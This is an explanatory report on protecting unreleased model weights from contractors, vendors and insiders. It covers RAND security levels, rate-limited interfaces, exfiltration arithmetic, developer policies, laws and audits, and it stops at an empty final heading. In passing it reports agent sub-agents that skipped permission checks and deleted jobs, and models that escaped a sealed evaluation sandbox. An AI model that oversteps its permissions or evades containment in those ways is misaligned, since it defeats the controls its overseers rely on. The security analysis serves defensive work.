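A batch that passes still needs approval before it enters the training set. The developer can have an engineer sign off each batch and record its checksum, a short code computed from the file's contents. If anyone edits the file after approval, its checksum will no longer match the recorded one. Teams are under pressure to do this quickly. In its job postings, Anthropic wants engineers to remove bottlenecks on the way into the training mix and to turn a rough task idea into a checked task in hours instead of days.

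The training job reads the approved batch using its own login, which belongs to a program rather than a person. This login can read training data and write checkpoints. The rating platform's login can do neither. Contractors have no accounts on the training system, so an attacker couldn't use their stolen passwords to log in there.

Running the rating platform and the training jobs under separate accounts is probably the most important control. If they shared one account, an attacker who took over the platform could reach the checkpoints, however carefully the developer had checked contractors' logins.

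The developer loads the new checkpoint onto an inference server and offers it to raters under a code name. The code name makes it harder for contractors to leak news of a coming release, and it keeps them from favouring an answer just because it comes from the newer model.

Code names offer less protection. Handshake called its OpenAI project Project Stagecraft internally, but Business Insider learned both the name and the client, and reviewed dozens of pages of project documents. Vendors also commonly ask contractors to sign confidentiality agreements, which give the company grounds to sue and may deter people who expect to be caught, but can't prevent a leak. Withholding the client's name from contractors is safer, as on the Mercor project where managers spoke only of "the client".

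### Checking and monitoring the workers

Logins and keys can't show whether the person at the keyboard is the one the vendor hired, so vendors check identities, sometimes repeatedly. Under Scale AI's *Privacy Policy*, the company and its service providers, such as the verification firm Persona, may collect images of government ID, selfies, and video or audio recordings when people sign up and at regular intervals afterwards. The stated purpose is to protect the service and reduce fraud. Repeated checks make it harder to sell or lend an account, but they don't reveal whether the account's owner plans to misuse it.

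A vendor can also suspend accounts. Five contractors on OpenAI projects said that Handshake suspended them without warning around the start of 2026, according to Briefly's *Some contractors who worked on OpenAI projects say Handshake AI is withholding*, a summary of a Business Insider article. Four said they weren't paid for their work. Handshake's support staff told one contractor that possible reasons included "discrepancies" in the credentials provided. Fast suspension is useful when an attacker has taken over an account, but an honest worker loses income if the vendor is wrong.

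Developers can also set conditions for vendors. Anthropic's outside partners must now meet certain conditions before they run its pre-release models without safeguards, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*. The conditions followed incidents in evaluations that one partner had built. It's unclear whether they also apply to data vendors.

The most intrusive control is monitoring people while they work. In October 2026 the European privacy group noyb filed five complaints against Scale AI in France, Italy, the Netherlands and Austria, which it announced in *AI training platform Outlier illegally surveils European platform workers* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny, the complaints allege that up to 19 trackers follow Outlier workers and that the platform records their keystrokes and mouse movements every few seconds. DiPLab, a research collective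 in Paris, found that the resulting file could be turned into a video of an entire work session.

Scale rejected the allegations, saying it discloses its practices and that contributors agree to them. Regulators had not established any wrongdoing as of early November, according to *The people training AI say they're being surveilled* (Popular AI, 2026).

Recordings like these could help a vendor spot a contractor who copies out answers or lets someone else do the work, but security may not be their main purpose. Scale workers told Eastern Eye that tools could track their activity and take screenshots, and a source at Scale said this was done to pay workers accurately. If so, a record of hours worked might be enough, with much less intrusion.

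Some tracking may even weaken confidentiality. *Scale AI faces 5 GDPR complaints over tracking of Outlier AI trainers* (Rijo, 2026) reports noyb's allegation that advertising pixels from TikTok, LinkedIn and Facebook ran while Outlier freelancers worked. Pixels are small pieces of code that report a visitor's activity to an advertising company. The allegation doesn't establish that they captured any model answers. But scripts loaded from another company can often read what the page displays, so a platform that handles unreleased models has good reason to exclude them.

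### What the controls cost

Security checks take up paid time. If they took five minutes of every hour, a project paying 3,000 people $50 an hour would spend $12,500 an hour on them. Short projects lose the largest share of their time, because a day spent on identity checks and a new laptop is half of a two-day job. A developer might reasonably skip managed devices for people who only write examples and require them for those who talk to unreleased models.

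Monitoring also creates new collections of sensitive data. A screenshot taken during a rating task may show the prompt, the unreleased model's answers, the project instructions and whatever else the contractor had open. If Mercor's roughly 30,000 daily contractors each worked six hours, with one screenshot every ten minutes (both figures are illustrative), the company would collect more than a million images a day. Leaks are a real risk. Nolan reported that hackers published what appeared to be videos of contractors after the Mercor breach.

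Deleting recordings quickly reduces what a thief can take, but it can also destroy evidence. Anthropic's review depended on conversations going back eleven months. It didn't need video of anyone's screen or face, so a vendor could keep conversation text for a year or more and delete screen recordings within weeks.

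## How do developers restrict access to the weights themselves?

Keeping contractors off the training system achieves little if the developer's own engineers can copy a checkpoint to a laptop. An attacker could target an engineer instead of a vendor, or an engineer could decide to steal the weights. RAND's recommendations for SL3, its first level meant to stop insiders, address both cases. RAND recommends giving vendors and other third-party services no access to the weights, and letting authorised staff use the weights only through interfaces that make copying difficult.

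An appendix to RAND's 2024 report gives a design for restricting access to weights, with suggested limits on people and data. Developers have disclosed much less about their own systems, so the design is mainly useful as something to compare those systems with.

### Where the weights are, and who may copy them

At SL2, weights stay on servers and off laptops. Researchers may still copy them from one server to another, and the security team has to search for copies that break the rules. SL3 allows only a few centrally managed locations, perhaps one each for training, research and the public-facing service, and staff can't add another. The machines there don't run less secure programs, and the developer doesn't share them with other organisations, although cloud customers commonly share machines.

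Sometimes a developer has to copy the full weights, for example to open a new data centre. RAND recommends that several people approve each copy, including a senior executive such as the head of information security, and that they fix the number of copies in advance. It also recommends that at most 20 people be able to make copies.

The ban on third-party access doesn't rule out renting computers. RAND accepts cloud storage at SL3 if the network is dedicated to sensitive data. Partners that run Anthropic's models in their own environments must match the company's security controls, according to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025). These controls include code review by several people, protection against insiders and an approval step before anyone deploys a model. Unlike a data vendor, a cloud provider needs the weights on its machines to do its work.

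### Three ways to use weights without taking them

RAND describes three kinds of interface for SL3 and leaves room for a security team to reject some or add others.

| Interface | What the user can do | What prevents copying | Maximum number of people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewed functions | Run or train the model through a few fixed operations | The operations reveal too little | None given |
| Output-limited server | Run any code on the weights | Results leave very slowly | 100 |
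| Isolated network | Run any code and see unlimited results | Nothing connects to the outside | 50 |

Developers can let people use the weights only through reviewed functions, each of which the security team certifies as hard to abuse. An inference function, for example, takes text and returns tokens or logits. Contractors can send prompts through this interface without receiving the logits.

Training needs two more functions, which RAND would open only to trusted researchers. The first takes embedding vectors, the lists of numbers that represent tokens inside the model, runs them through the model and returns the results from the final layer. The researcher's code then works out how wrong those results are and in which direction each should move. The second function takes these corrections, called gradients, passes them backwards through the model and returns the gradients for the inputs.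 The protected system can update the weights without showing them to anyone. A researcher could use these functions to test a new way of training on contractors' ratings, because the ratings affect only how the researcher's code scores the final results.

Before certifying a function, reviewers have to consider what someone could learn from calling it millions of times, as well as whether it copies the weights directly. For example, if a function returns the weight at a given position, a script can collect all the weights by calling it once for every position. RAND also warns against letting engineers run the model with any loss function, the formula that measures its error, and see the result, because an engineer could write a formula whose result reveals some of the weights.

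Researchers also want to run code that nobody has reviewed yet. For this, RAND suggests a server with two connections. One only accepts code and data, and the other sends out results at a limited rate, such as 400 kilobytes an hour, so the code can read every weight but can't send many of them out.

An isolated network suits work that needs even more freedom. The computers have no network connection, and USB, Bluetooth and similar connections are disabled, but engineers can print or display as much as they like. Guards or scanners stop people from carrying storage devices in or out. This assumes that people can't take much away in their heads or on paper, which seems safe for now. A page with 3,000 characters of code, each standing for one 4-bit weight, holds 1.5 kilobytes, so 250 gigabytes would fill about 170 million pages. Hidden cameras and other small devices are a more realistic worry,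 and RAND expects them to become harder to detect. Isolated rooms are also expensive and difficult to provide for a large research staff.

These interfaces would help little if an engineer could edit the code that enforces the limits. At SL3, at least two people must approve changes to sensitive code, with no emergency override or other way to bypass approval. Permissions also expire unless renewed.

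### How slow is slow enough?

RAND's suggested target for the output-limited server is a total of less than 1% of the weights' size per year. For a 1-terabyte model, 1% is 10 gigabytes. A limit of 400 kilobytes an hour meets the target easily, since it comes to 3.5 gigabytes a year, or 0.35%. (The report also describes this rate as about 100 bits per second, but it is really about 111 bytes per second, eight or nine times as much.)

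The report's other example is a quota of 1 gigabyte a month for each approved researcher, with a cap on the number of accounts, such as 50. This doesn't meet the target, because a single researcher could take out 12 gigabytes a year, which is already 1.2% of the model, and 50 could take out 600 gigabytes.

A thief may not need the whole terabyte either. If the developer stores each weight in 16 bits, rounding the weights to 4 bits would shrink the file to 250 gigabytes, and RAND assumes that such a copy could still perform well.

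| Output limit | Output per year | Share of the 1 TB model | Time to take a 250 GB copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 KB an hour, one server | 3.5 GB | 0.35% | 71 years |
| 1 GB a month, one account | 12 GB | 1.2% | 21 years |
| 1 GB a month, 50 accounts | 600 GB | 60% | 5 months |
| 1 GB a month, 100 accounts | 1,200 GB | 120% | 2½ months |
| 1% a year in total | 10 GB | 1% | 25 years |

The row for 100 accounts is there because RAND's separate cap on people allows 100 to use this kind of interface.

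The quota works well against one dishonest researcher, who would need 21 years. It is much weaker against an attacker who breaks into the researchers' shared login system and uses all 50 quotas, which is more likely than 50 researchers conspiring. Monitoring might catch this, since every account would suddenly be using its full allowance, but the developer would have only five months to notice.

So developers need to limit the total data that leaves, regardless of how much they allow each person. The same applies to servers, since ten servers each sending 400 kilobytes an hour would together exceed the 1% target. Dividing 10 gigabytes a year among 50 researchers gives each about 17 megabytes a month. That is plenty for text logs and charts, but it would be a big cut for anyone used to a gigabyte.

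Even 1% may be too high if the developer calculates it from the full file size. Many large models are mixtures of experts, which divide much of the network into parts and use only a few of them for each token. RAND thinks a quarter of such a model's weights might be enough to provide dangerous capabilities. In the example, a quarter of the weights, stored at 4 bits each, is 62.5 gigabytes, which 50 accounts could take in just over five weeks. The report therefore recommends calculating the limit as if the model were at least ten times smaller than it is in memory. For a 1-terabyte model, 1% is then at most 1 gigabyte a year for all researchers combined, while the quota allows each of them that much every month.

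Bigger models are easier to protect with rate limits. Fifty accounts would need about two and a half years to copy a model the size of Kimi K3, which is 1.56 terabytes, most of it already in a 4-bit format. They would need 18 days to copy a 30-gigabyte model. RAND accepts that rate limits may stop being practical if much smaller models become dangerous.

### What SL4 adds

The SL3 output limit applies to researchers running their own code, not to the answers the model gives users. An attacker who had taken over an inference server could try to hide pieces of the weights in those answers. At SL4, RAND limits the total data leaving the protected system each year, including ordinary answers, to a small share of the weights' size. It suggests 5% but says more research is needed to set the figure accurately.

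Hardware enforces this limit, for example through a cable that can't carry more data, so even an attacker who controls every program on the server can't raise it. At 5% a year, the 250-gigabyte copy would take five years.

An annual limit of 5% of the model's size could severely restrict contractors' work. For a 1-terabyte model, that is 50 gigabytes, or about 8 million thousand-word answers a year. Anthropic's contractors had about 133 million exchanges with its models in eleven months. If the replies averaged 300 words (an illustrative figure), they took up about 240 gigabytes, nearly five times the annual limit, not counting replies to customers. Compression might shrink the text to a third of that size, which would still exceed the limit.

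A larger model would have a larger allowance, and the developer could spread the traffic over several protected systems, each with its own copy of the weights and its own limit. But an attacker who controlled all of them could take a different part from each. A developer that wants to serve millions of people probably can't keep to 5% in total. It might do better to apply strict limits to research and training systems, which need to send out little data, and protect its inference servers by other means.

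The storage is also more isolated at SL4. The weights stay on a server, or in a whole data centre, that is physically separate from everything else and has only a few defined connections. RAND suspects that standard cloud services can't provide this. Each connection passes through simple, specialised hardware that accepts requests for inference, and for training if necessary, but can't run other programs. Changes to the interface code wait at least 24 hours for approval, so that someone with several stolen accounts can't propose and approve a change overnight. To test the isolation, the developer also runs software inside the system that repeatedly attempts to get out.

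Another SL4 measure, confidential computing, protects weights while a computer is using them. Developers can encrypt weights on disk and on the way between machines, but the processor has to decrypt them to do the arithmetic. At that point, someone with full control of the machine can normally read them from memory. Confidential computing uses a trusted execution environment, a protected area in the hardware that even the machine's administrator can't look into. In RAND's version, it works as follows:

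1. The protected area generates an encryption key, which never leaves it.
2. The developer stores the weights encrypted with that key.
3. The hardware runs only code that the developer has audited and signed.
4. That code decrypts the weights, runs inference and outputs only the model's response.

In 2024 the experts RAND consulted overwhelmingly considered confidential computing important, even though the technology for AI processors was new and perhaps not ready for everyday use. The versions available then didn't protect against physical attacks. That would be a serious weakness if a developer used it to run its model on a data vendor's servers, because the vendor would have the machines in its own building.

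### What developers say they have built

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (31 August 2026), the most recent source, reports that fewer accounts, human or automated, now have permanent access to the systems where the company keeps weights and customer data. Its computing clusters now block all outbound traffic by default, and its internal services must verify each other's identity before they communicate. Most of this work began in April, when Anthropic decided that its exposure was growing faster than its defences. It moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and some researchers stopped training models so they could help.

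Counting automated accounts is important because AI agents now do much of the work inside these companies, and a cap on the number of people does little to restrict access if each person can start any number of agents with the same permissions. ai.rud.is describes an incident in which an Anthropic employee gave an agent an open-ended task on a cluster with very sensitive resources. Old instructions caused the agent to start sub-agents that skipped permission checks, and one of them deleted a large number of jobs. Automated monitoring covered none of these agents, so Anthropic found out only because of the deletion. Nothing indicates that the agents touched any weights, and Anthropic has since added controls that would very likely have stopped the sub-agents from skipping the checks.

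OpenAI also tightened its research systems in August 2026, after its models used an unknown flaw to escape a sealed sandbox during an evaluation. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes stronger sandboxes for programs that run model-written or other untrusted code, which presumably include training environments from vendors. OpenAI designed its new network controls so that one compromised program can't reach the internet or other internal networks on its own. It also reduced standing privileges, though it didn't say who can read the weights.

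Anthropic has given the fullest list of protections specifically for weights. It named ten controls in a February 2026 risk report on Claude Opus 4.6 and listed the same ten in its August report.

An attacker who has an engineer's password also needs the engineer's hardware key and a device that Anthropic manages and has approved. The attacker might instead steal a session token, which proves to a server that someone has already logged in. But the servers reject sensitive operations from outside approved network locations, and accounts with special privileges have to log in again every hour. Infecting the engineer's laptop would get around the location check, so Anthropic allows only approved software to run on employees' devices. Anthropic also divides its network, which makes it harder to move from a less sensitive system to one with weights.

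An attacker who gets through all this still needs a second employee's approval to access the weights. Under the procedure Anthropic described in May 2025, the person asking must use a physical security key and give a reason, and the second person must approve at the time of the request. The permission then expires automatically. One stolen account is therefore not enough to get access, provided that the second person actually considers the request.

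The remaining controls make it hard to get the weights out. Storage rules stop anyone from writing them to a location outside Anthropic's security perimeter, central monitoring looks for unusual activity, and output limits slow large transfers so that there is time to react. A terabyte takes about 13 minutes to transfer at 10 gigabits per second, but nine days at 10 megabits per second. The slower transfer would also stand out among the small amounts of data that normally leave.

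Anthropic hasn't published its limits. In May 2025 it called them "preliminary" and expected that they would eventually be low enough to make it very difficult to steal weights undetected. It also thought it might one day have to keep weights on networks with no outside connection, as in RAND's isolated interface. Its progress is unclear because its August 2026 report redacts caveats on six of the ten controls, according to ai.rud.is, and doesn't identify which six.

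Anthropic doesn't claim that these controls stop nation states or "sophisticated insiders", meaning people who have or can request access to systems that process weights. RAND wants to cap the number of these insiders. With fewer of them, the developer has to trust fewer people not to do what its technical controls can't prevent.

Anthropic expects protecting the weights to get harder. It keeps adding computing capacity from providers whose security varies, and, as ai.rud.is explains, blocking other ways to copy or misuse a model makes stealing the weights more attractive.

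Google DeepMind has mostly published security targets. According to the analysis *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, the current version of the company's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), published in April, raises the standard for misuse risks to "Security Level 2+", which adds protection against insiders and well-resourced non-state attackers to RAND's SL2. RAND doesn't cover those attackers until SL3, but readers can't tell from a target whether a researcher at the company can open a weight file. Google DeepMind (2025) says that it applies security measures before models reach its capability thresholds. If so, unreleased checkpoints should get some of this protection too.

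OpenAI's most detailed description of its weight security is a June 2024 post on its research infrastructure. The company said that it blocked outbound connections by default and kept a short list of permitted ones. Where possible, it used private links to outside services so that traffic didn't have to cross the internet. For unreleased weights, it also required several people to approve each grant of access and used detection methods that it didn't disclose, according to Maginative's *OpenAI Shares Insights on How It's Securing AI Research Infrastructure*. In a separate safety update, OpenAI said it was exploring confidential computing for AI processors. OpenAI (2025) was less specific, mentioning strict access controls and "novel controls" still under study.

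Anthropic and OpenAI have both reported using two of RAND's main ideas, output restrictions and approval by more than one person. Neither has published a total output limit or the number of people who can read its weights. An outsider would need both figures to repeat the calculations above for a real developer.

### Why research software gets in the way

Popular tools for debugging models and studying their internals don't fit any of RAND's three interfaces without modification. They typically load the weights into the same program that runs the researcher's code. This lets the researcher inspect or change any number in the model, but also save a full copy with a line or two of code.

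Moving the tools to an output-limited server is difficult because interpretability researchers often save a model's activations, the intermediate numbers it computes while processing text. If a model has 100 layers and each produces 10,000 such numbers per token, at two bytes each (illustrative figures), its activations take up 2 megabytes per token. Exporting them for a 500-token text would use up a researcher's monthly gigabyte. The researcher would have to run the analysis on the server, along with any other software it needs, including AI assistants, and export only the results.

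At SL4, the developer would also have to review every program on devices with access to the weights. RAND expects popular machine-learning platforms to fail a strict review because they rely on so much outside code. Securing or replacing them would take a great deal of work.

OpenAI said that its new security requirements caused great expense and delayed research. In mid-August 2026, a significant number of training and evaluation runs for its upcoming model, Astra, were still on hold until staff could move them to more secure systems. The alternative is to let some tools bypass the controls, but each exception gives an attacker a way to the weights that avoids at least some of the protections. In May 2025, Anthropic listed reducing such exceptions among its next steps.

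## What do company policies and laws require?

Developers' safety policies and the new AI laws address stolen weights in some detail but contain very little about data vendors. None of those discussed here plainly prohibits a vendor from reading the weights. Instead, developers promise to stop certain groups of attackers, or laws require them to have security measures of some kind. Whether a promise covers a vendor's staff can depend on how the developer defines "insider", which people have publicly debated in Anthropic's case.

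### Anthropic's promises

The clearest promise was in version 2.2 (May 2025) of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, a voluntary policy on catastrophic risks. Anthropic set a standard called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) for models that might help people make chemical or biological weapons. The security half of that standard required the company to be "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights".

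Anthropic promised to stop hacktivists, criminal groups, terrorists, corporate espionage teams, its own employees, and state-sponsored programmes that don't single out a target. It excluded about ten non-state groups with the resources of a state, and states that target Anthropic specifically. In a footnote, it also excluded insiders working for a state and "sophisticated" insiders, meaning those who have access to systems that process weights or can request it. The promise still covered "basic" insiders, who have no such access.

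A contractor who rates answers is at most a basic insider. Sending a message to a model does in a sense use a system that processes weights, but if that made someone a sophisticated insider, every paying customer would be one. If contractors aren't insiders, they are ordinary outsiders, and so is a criminal who steals a contractor's password. Anthropic had therefore promised to keep the weights from nearly everyone at a data vendor, although the promise didn't mention data vendors.

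Anthropic first excluded sophisticated insiders in version 2.2. It argued that the weapons risk came from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, and that this was more likely to happen through a jailbreak (a prompt that defeats the safeguards) than through theft. It also thought few employees could steal the weights. But a single thief can publish the weights and give large numbers of people an unguarded model, as happened with Meta's LLaMA in 2023.

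Anthropic rewrote its *Responsible Scaling Policy* in February 2026. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, explains that the old policy set out the safeguards required at each level of capability and committed Anthropic to pause development if it didn't have them. Version 3.4 (2026), in effect since July, separates what the company plans to do from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and Anthropic doesn't commit to following the industry recommendations unilaterally.

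Anthropic still uses the name ASL-3 for its current protections, which it plans to maintain or improve. Its February 2026 risk report excluded largely the same attackers as before, including sophisticated insiders. Anthropic can change a particular security measure described in a risk report without breaking its policy, as long as it tracks and reports noteworthy changes.

The industry recommendations are stricter. For AI that can automate or dramatically speed up AI research, Anthropic recommends security roughly at RAND's SL4 and protection against malicious insiders with the highest level of access. It will consider this threshold met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or if it observes or expects AI progress at twice the earlier rate, plausibly in large part because AI is automating the research. At that threshold, Anthropic itself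 plans to run research projects on security against the best-resourced attackers, but its plans give no date for reaching SL4.

Anthropic has published less about suppliers. Its Transparency Hub has one sentence about "inspection and control measures" for its supply chain (Anthropic, 2025). According to the same page, outside evaluators test models through an API, while internal evaluations run on Anthropic's own infrastructure. There is no matching statement for data vendors. The executive responsible for the scaling policy also reviews major contracts for consistency with it. Anthropic's example is a deployment partnership, but a large data contract might also qualify.

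### Are a cloud company's staff insiders?

In November 2025, Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, argued that Anthropic was probably breaking its own policy. Anthropic had promised to stop corporate espionage teams, but its models run in data centres belonging to Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which might have such teams themselves. *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* (Habryka, 2025) argues that a team with a senior executive's backing could get physical access to a machine running Claude, alter the access logs, and read the weights from memory. Anthropic had published a paper on what it would take to prevent this, which Habryka took as a sign that ordinary data centres could not yet do so.

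Habryka thought this was unlikely, estimating about a 6% chance that any of the three would consider an attempt worth the risk within a year. But a promise to be protected against a group applies even if the group is unlikely to attack.

Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy head of information security, replied that the company applied ASL-3 protections in all its cloud environments and had made no exceptions, but that he couldn't discuss particular partners. Holden Karnofsky, who also works at Anthropic, replied that the threat was outside the policy's scope because the May 2025 change had excluded sophisticated insiders. He also doubted that executives would want to steal from a partner, and thought that at current capability levels the main concern was individuals or small groups of terrorists.

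This reply works only if a cloud company's staff can count as Anthropic insiders. Karnofsky cited the definition of an insider used by CISA, the US cybersecurity agency. It covers people an organisation has authorised to use its resources, with contractors and vendors as examples. Habryka thought the word in Anthropic's policy meant employees, or at most Anthropic's own contractors as well. Habryka estimated that Karnofsky's reading would put 2,000 to 3,000 people in the excluded group, when readers of the policy had expected 50 to 100.

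There is some support both for counting suppliers' staff as insiders and for counting them as outsiders. Security specialists use "insider" for people at suppliers. But Anthropic's list of attackers includes "internal employees", and the footnote on insiders is attached to that phrase. In its May 2025 report on ASL-3, Anthropic also classed attacks on cloud providers as supply-chain attacks, which is consistent with treating the providers' staff as outsiders.

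Karnofsky then narrowed the claim, saying he had used "sophisticated insiders" to mean people with permission to access the weights, not everyone who could reach the machines. He thought partner staff with physical access but no such permission were within the policy's scope. His impression was that Anthropic was highly protected against them, though he didn't know all the details of how it had vetted its partners' controls.

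That mostly gives up the argument from scope, so for those staff, what matters is whether the protections work. Another commenter pointed to Amazon's Nitro system, which gives Amazon's own administrators no way to log in to customers' data. The security firm NCC Group had reviewed the system and found no gaps in that claim. Habryka answered that people with unlimited access to hardware have a long record of breaking into it. Nitro protects well against a rogue administrator, but less well against a team that has tools, time and the cooperation of the building's owner.

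So Habryka was right that the policy was unclear, but hasn't shown that Anthropic broke it. Anthropic hasn't published the evidence that would settle whether it did. Its assurances deserve some weight, but it has made mistakes. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) describes errors the company found in its training, monitoring, evaluation and security processes while developing Claude Mythos Preview. The company didn't think these errors posed significant safety risks, but considered its standard of rigour insufficient for more capable models.

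Karnofsky promised to push for clearer wording in the next version. Version 3.4 no longer contains the list of attackers, and the February 2026 risk report still defines sophisticated insiders by their access to "systems that process model weights". Neither document makes clear whether a partner's staff can be insiders.

Contractors at a data vendor normally have no permission to read weights and no physical access to the machines, so they are in scope under every interpretation. That would change if a developer ran its model on the vendor's servers, which would put the vendor in the same position as the cloud companies, probably with much less money to spend on security.

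### Other developers

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework lists security controls for models with "High" capability, including least-privilege access, supply-chain security and regular outside audits. OpenAI arranges the list by type of control, not by attacker, so it does not define an insider or clearly promise to stop any particular group. If a model reached the higher "Critical" level, OpenAI would halt development until it had specified adequate safeguards and security controls.

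Google DeepMind uses RAND's security levels. Its current target for misuse risks, "Security Level 2+", covers insiders. The September 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework recommended SL3 for models that could greatly accelerate AI research and SL4 for models that could automate it. RAND doesn't make clear whether insiders include data vendors' staff, so Google DeepMind's use of its levels leaves the same question open. RAND gives company employees as its example of insiders and mostly discusses employees, but it also describes an attack through a subcontractor's stolen credential, which would work just as well at a data vendor.

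Meta's 2025 Frontier AI Framework comes closest to a rule that excludes vendors. If Meta judges a model to be high-risk, it doesn't release the model and limits access to a core research team. If it judges a model to be critical-risk, it stops development and limits access to a small number of experts. A vendor's contractors would presumably belong to neither group. Read literally, "access" includes queries, so Meta would also have to stop paying contractors to talk to these models. But the framework doesn't restrict vendors' access to models that Meta hasn't judged to be dangerous.

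xAI's 2025 framework has a single standard, security sufficient to stop a "motivated non-state actor" from stealing critical model information. A dishonest contractor is a motivated non-state actor, and so is a large criminal group. xAI doesn't distinguish between people with legitimate access and people without it, which makes the promise broad but hard to test.

### The European Union

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to ensure an "adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the model and its physical infrastructure. The Code of Practice, published in July 2025, explains how a developer can show that it complies. Signing the Code is voluntary, but developers that don't sign must still comply with the Act. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3% of their worldwide annual turnover or €15 million,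 whichever is higher. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the Code, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign.

A signatory must state which attackers its security should stop, including at least insiders and non-state outsiders. An appendix lists measures for unreleased weights. The developer should keep a register of every device and location that holds a copy, encrypt the weights in storage and in transit, and limit physical access to the people who need it. It should authorise only necessary people and programs to use interfaces to the weights, and harden those interfaces, for instance by limiting the rate of output. A developer can use other measures if they achieve the same objectives.

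The Code is unusual in mentioning contractors. It calls for background checks on employees and contractors who have, or might reasonably obtain, access to unreleased weights, and on those with access to the systems that control that access. This gives developers a reason to keep vendors away from the weights. If 50,000 contractors could plausibly reach them, the developer would need to check every contractor, but if the contractors can only use a rating page, the developer can argue that the duty doesn't apply to any of them.

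The security commitment also has a large exemption for any model less capable than one whose weights anyone can download. This makes sense for theft, since a thief would do better to download the stronger model. But each strong open-weight release from a company such as Moonshot AI may exempt other developers' weaker checkpoints, including those that contractors are still rating.

### California, New York and the White House

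California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models with very large amounts of computing power. Each company must publish and follow a safety framework that describes how it secures unreleased model weights against "unauthorized modification or transfer by internal or external parties".

The law covers a data vendor's staff whether they count as internal or external, so the dispute over the word "insider" doesn't arise here. But it requires companies to describe their security practices without setting a minimum standard, so a company could meet this requirement by publishing weak practices and following them. If it promised strong practices and neglected them, it could face a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, which is 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company covered.

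Anthropic covers its compliance with SB 53 in a Frontier Compliance Framework, which its Transparency Hub lists separately from its scaling policy (Anthropic, 2026). The company can revise the scaling policy as it likes because that policy is voluntary, but California can penalise the company for failing to follow the framework it publishes under the law.

SB 53 also requires companies to report critical safety incidents to the state, usually within 15 days. The theft of model weights counts as such an incident if it results in death or injury, so a theft that hasn't yet hurt anyone doesn't qualify on that ground, even though a warning would be most useful at that stage.

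New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The version that legislators passed in June 2025 required developers to report theft of model weights if it showed an increased risk of serious harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December on condition of amendments, which brought it close to California's law. The RAISE Act gives companies 72 hours to report an incident, and its fines rise to $3 million for repeat violations. Like California's law, it imposes duties on developers but not on data vendors.

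At the federal level, there are only voluntary commitments. Under the White House Accord of September 2026, six companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December (Reuters, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, 2026). None of the six is primarily a data vendor. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. They could apply to suppliers, for example by requiring a developer to list every outside firm with access to an unreleased model, but this is speculation until the text exists.

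### What a supplier audit checks

Because few laws cover this subject, a developer has to judge a vendor's security largely through contracts and audits. Data vendors commonly advertise two credentials, SOC 2 and ISO 27001. Anthropic also holds both, according to its May 2025 report.

SOC 2 is an accounting firm's report on a company's controls, based on criteria from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants. The company describes the system it wants examined. The audit always covers security, and the company can add availability, confidentiality, privacy and the accuracy of its processing. A Type 1 report covers whether the controls were well designed on a given date. For a Type 2 report, the auditor also tests whether the controls worked over several months, for instance by checking how quickly the company closed the accounts of a sample of people who left.

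ISO 27001 is an international standard for managing information security. A company assesses its risks, chooses controls, and justifies leaving out any of the 93 controls on the standard's list. Several of those controls concern suppliers. An outside body certifies the company, does a smaller check each year, and repeats the full audit every three years.

NIST SP 800-171 is a US government standard for companies, mostly defence contractors, that handle sensitive but unclassified government information. It has detailed requirements on access, logging and encryption. An unreleased commercial model isn't government information, so the standard applies only if a developer writes it into a contract. Anthropic has instead cited NIST 800-53, the larger catalogue of controls that 800-171 is based on.

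A developer can learn something useful about a vendor from any of these. A firm that takes six weeks to close old accounts is a bad choice for work with live models, and a Type 2 audit has a decent chance of finding this. But the results depend on what the vendor put in scope. An audit of its payroll and recruitment systems may not cover the server that holds the developer's API key. A SOC 2 report can also leave out the vendor's own suppliers, such as its cloud provider, and contractors' home computers can easily be out of scope too.

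None of the three has a specific test for unreleased models. An auditor can check whether a vendor protects the information it has classified as confidential, but if the vendor hasn't classified the model's answers that way, the auditor may have nothing to check. A developer concerned about this has to ask who can query the checkpoint, where the key is kept, how long the vendor keeps the answers, and whether the audit covered those systems.

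### Contractors who only query the model

| Source | Unreleased weights | Contractors' queries | The vendor's own security |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's policy | Planned protections, with public reports on changes | Access controls for users exempt from some filters | A general statement about suppliers |
| EU Code | Detailed measures | No specific rule for raters | No specific rule for data vendors |
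| California and New York | Duty to publish practices and follow them | No specific rule | None |
| White House Accord | Depends on standards due in January 2027 | Depends on the same standards | Depends on the same standards |
| SOC 2 and ISO 27001 | Only if in scope | Only if in scope | Yes, within the scope |

Neither security rules nor misuse rules clearly cover contractors' queries. Security rules are about stealing weights, and asking a model questions isn't obviously a way of doing that. Misuse rules apply mostly to the public product rather than the rating platforms contractors use.

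Anthropic's old policy came close to filling this gap. Before giving trusted users a model with reduced safeguards, the company had to set criteria for who qualified and show that other controls, such as vetting, monitoring and logging, provided equivalent assurance. Contractors who talked to models with the weapons filters off would seem to be an obvious case, but nobody had thought to apply the rule to them. Anthropic later admitted, in a passage quoted by The Next Web, that its February 2026 risk report "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface".

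The industry recommendations in version 3.4 are more explicit. Anthropic thinks developers at the automated-research threshold will probably need controls that stop employees and contractors, including the chief executive, from getting around an internal usage policy. It also recommends that developers account for internal tools with fewer restrictions than the public product, which describes a rating platform without filters. Anthropic itself plans to log all critical development activities and use AI to search the logs for security threats and worrying behaviour by insiders. It hasn't specified whether a vendor's contractors count as insiders, or whether rating a model's answers is a critical activity.

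## Can someone who only queries a model copy it?

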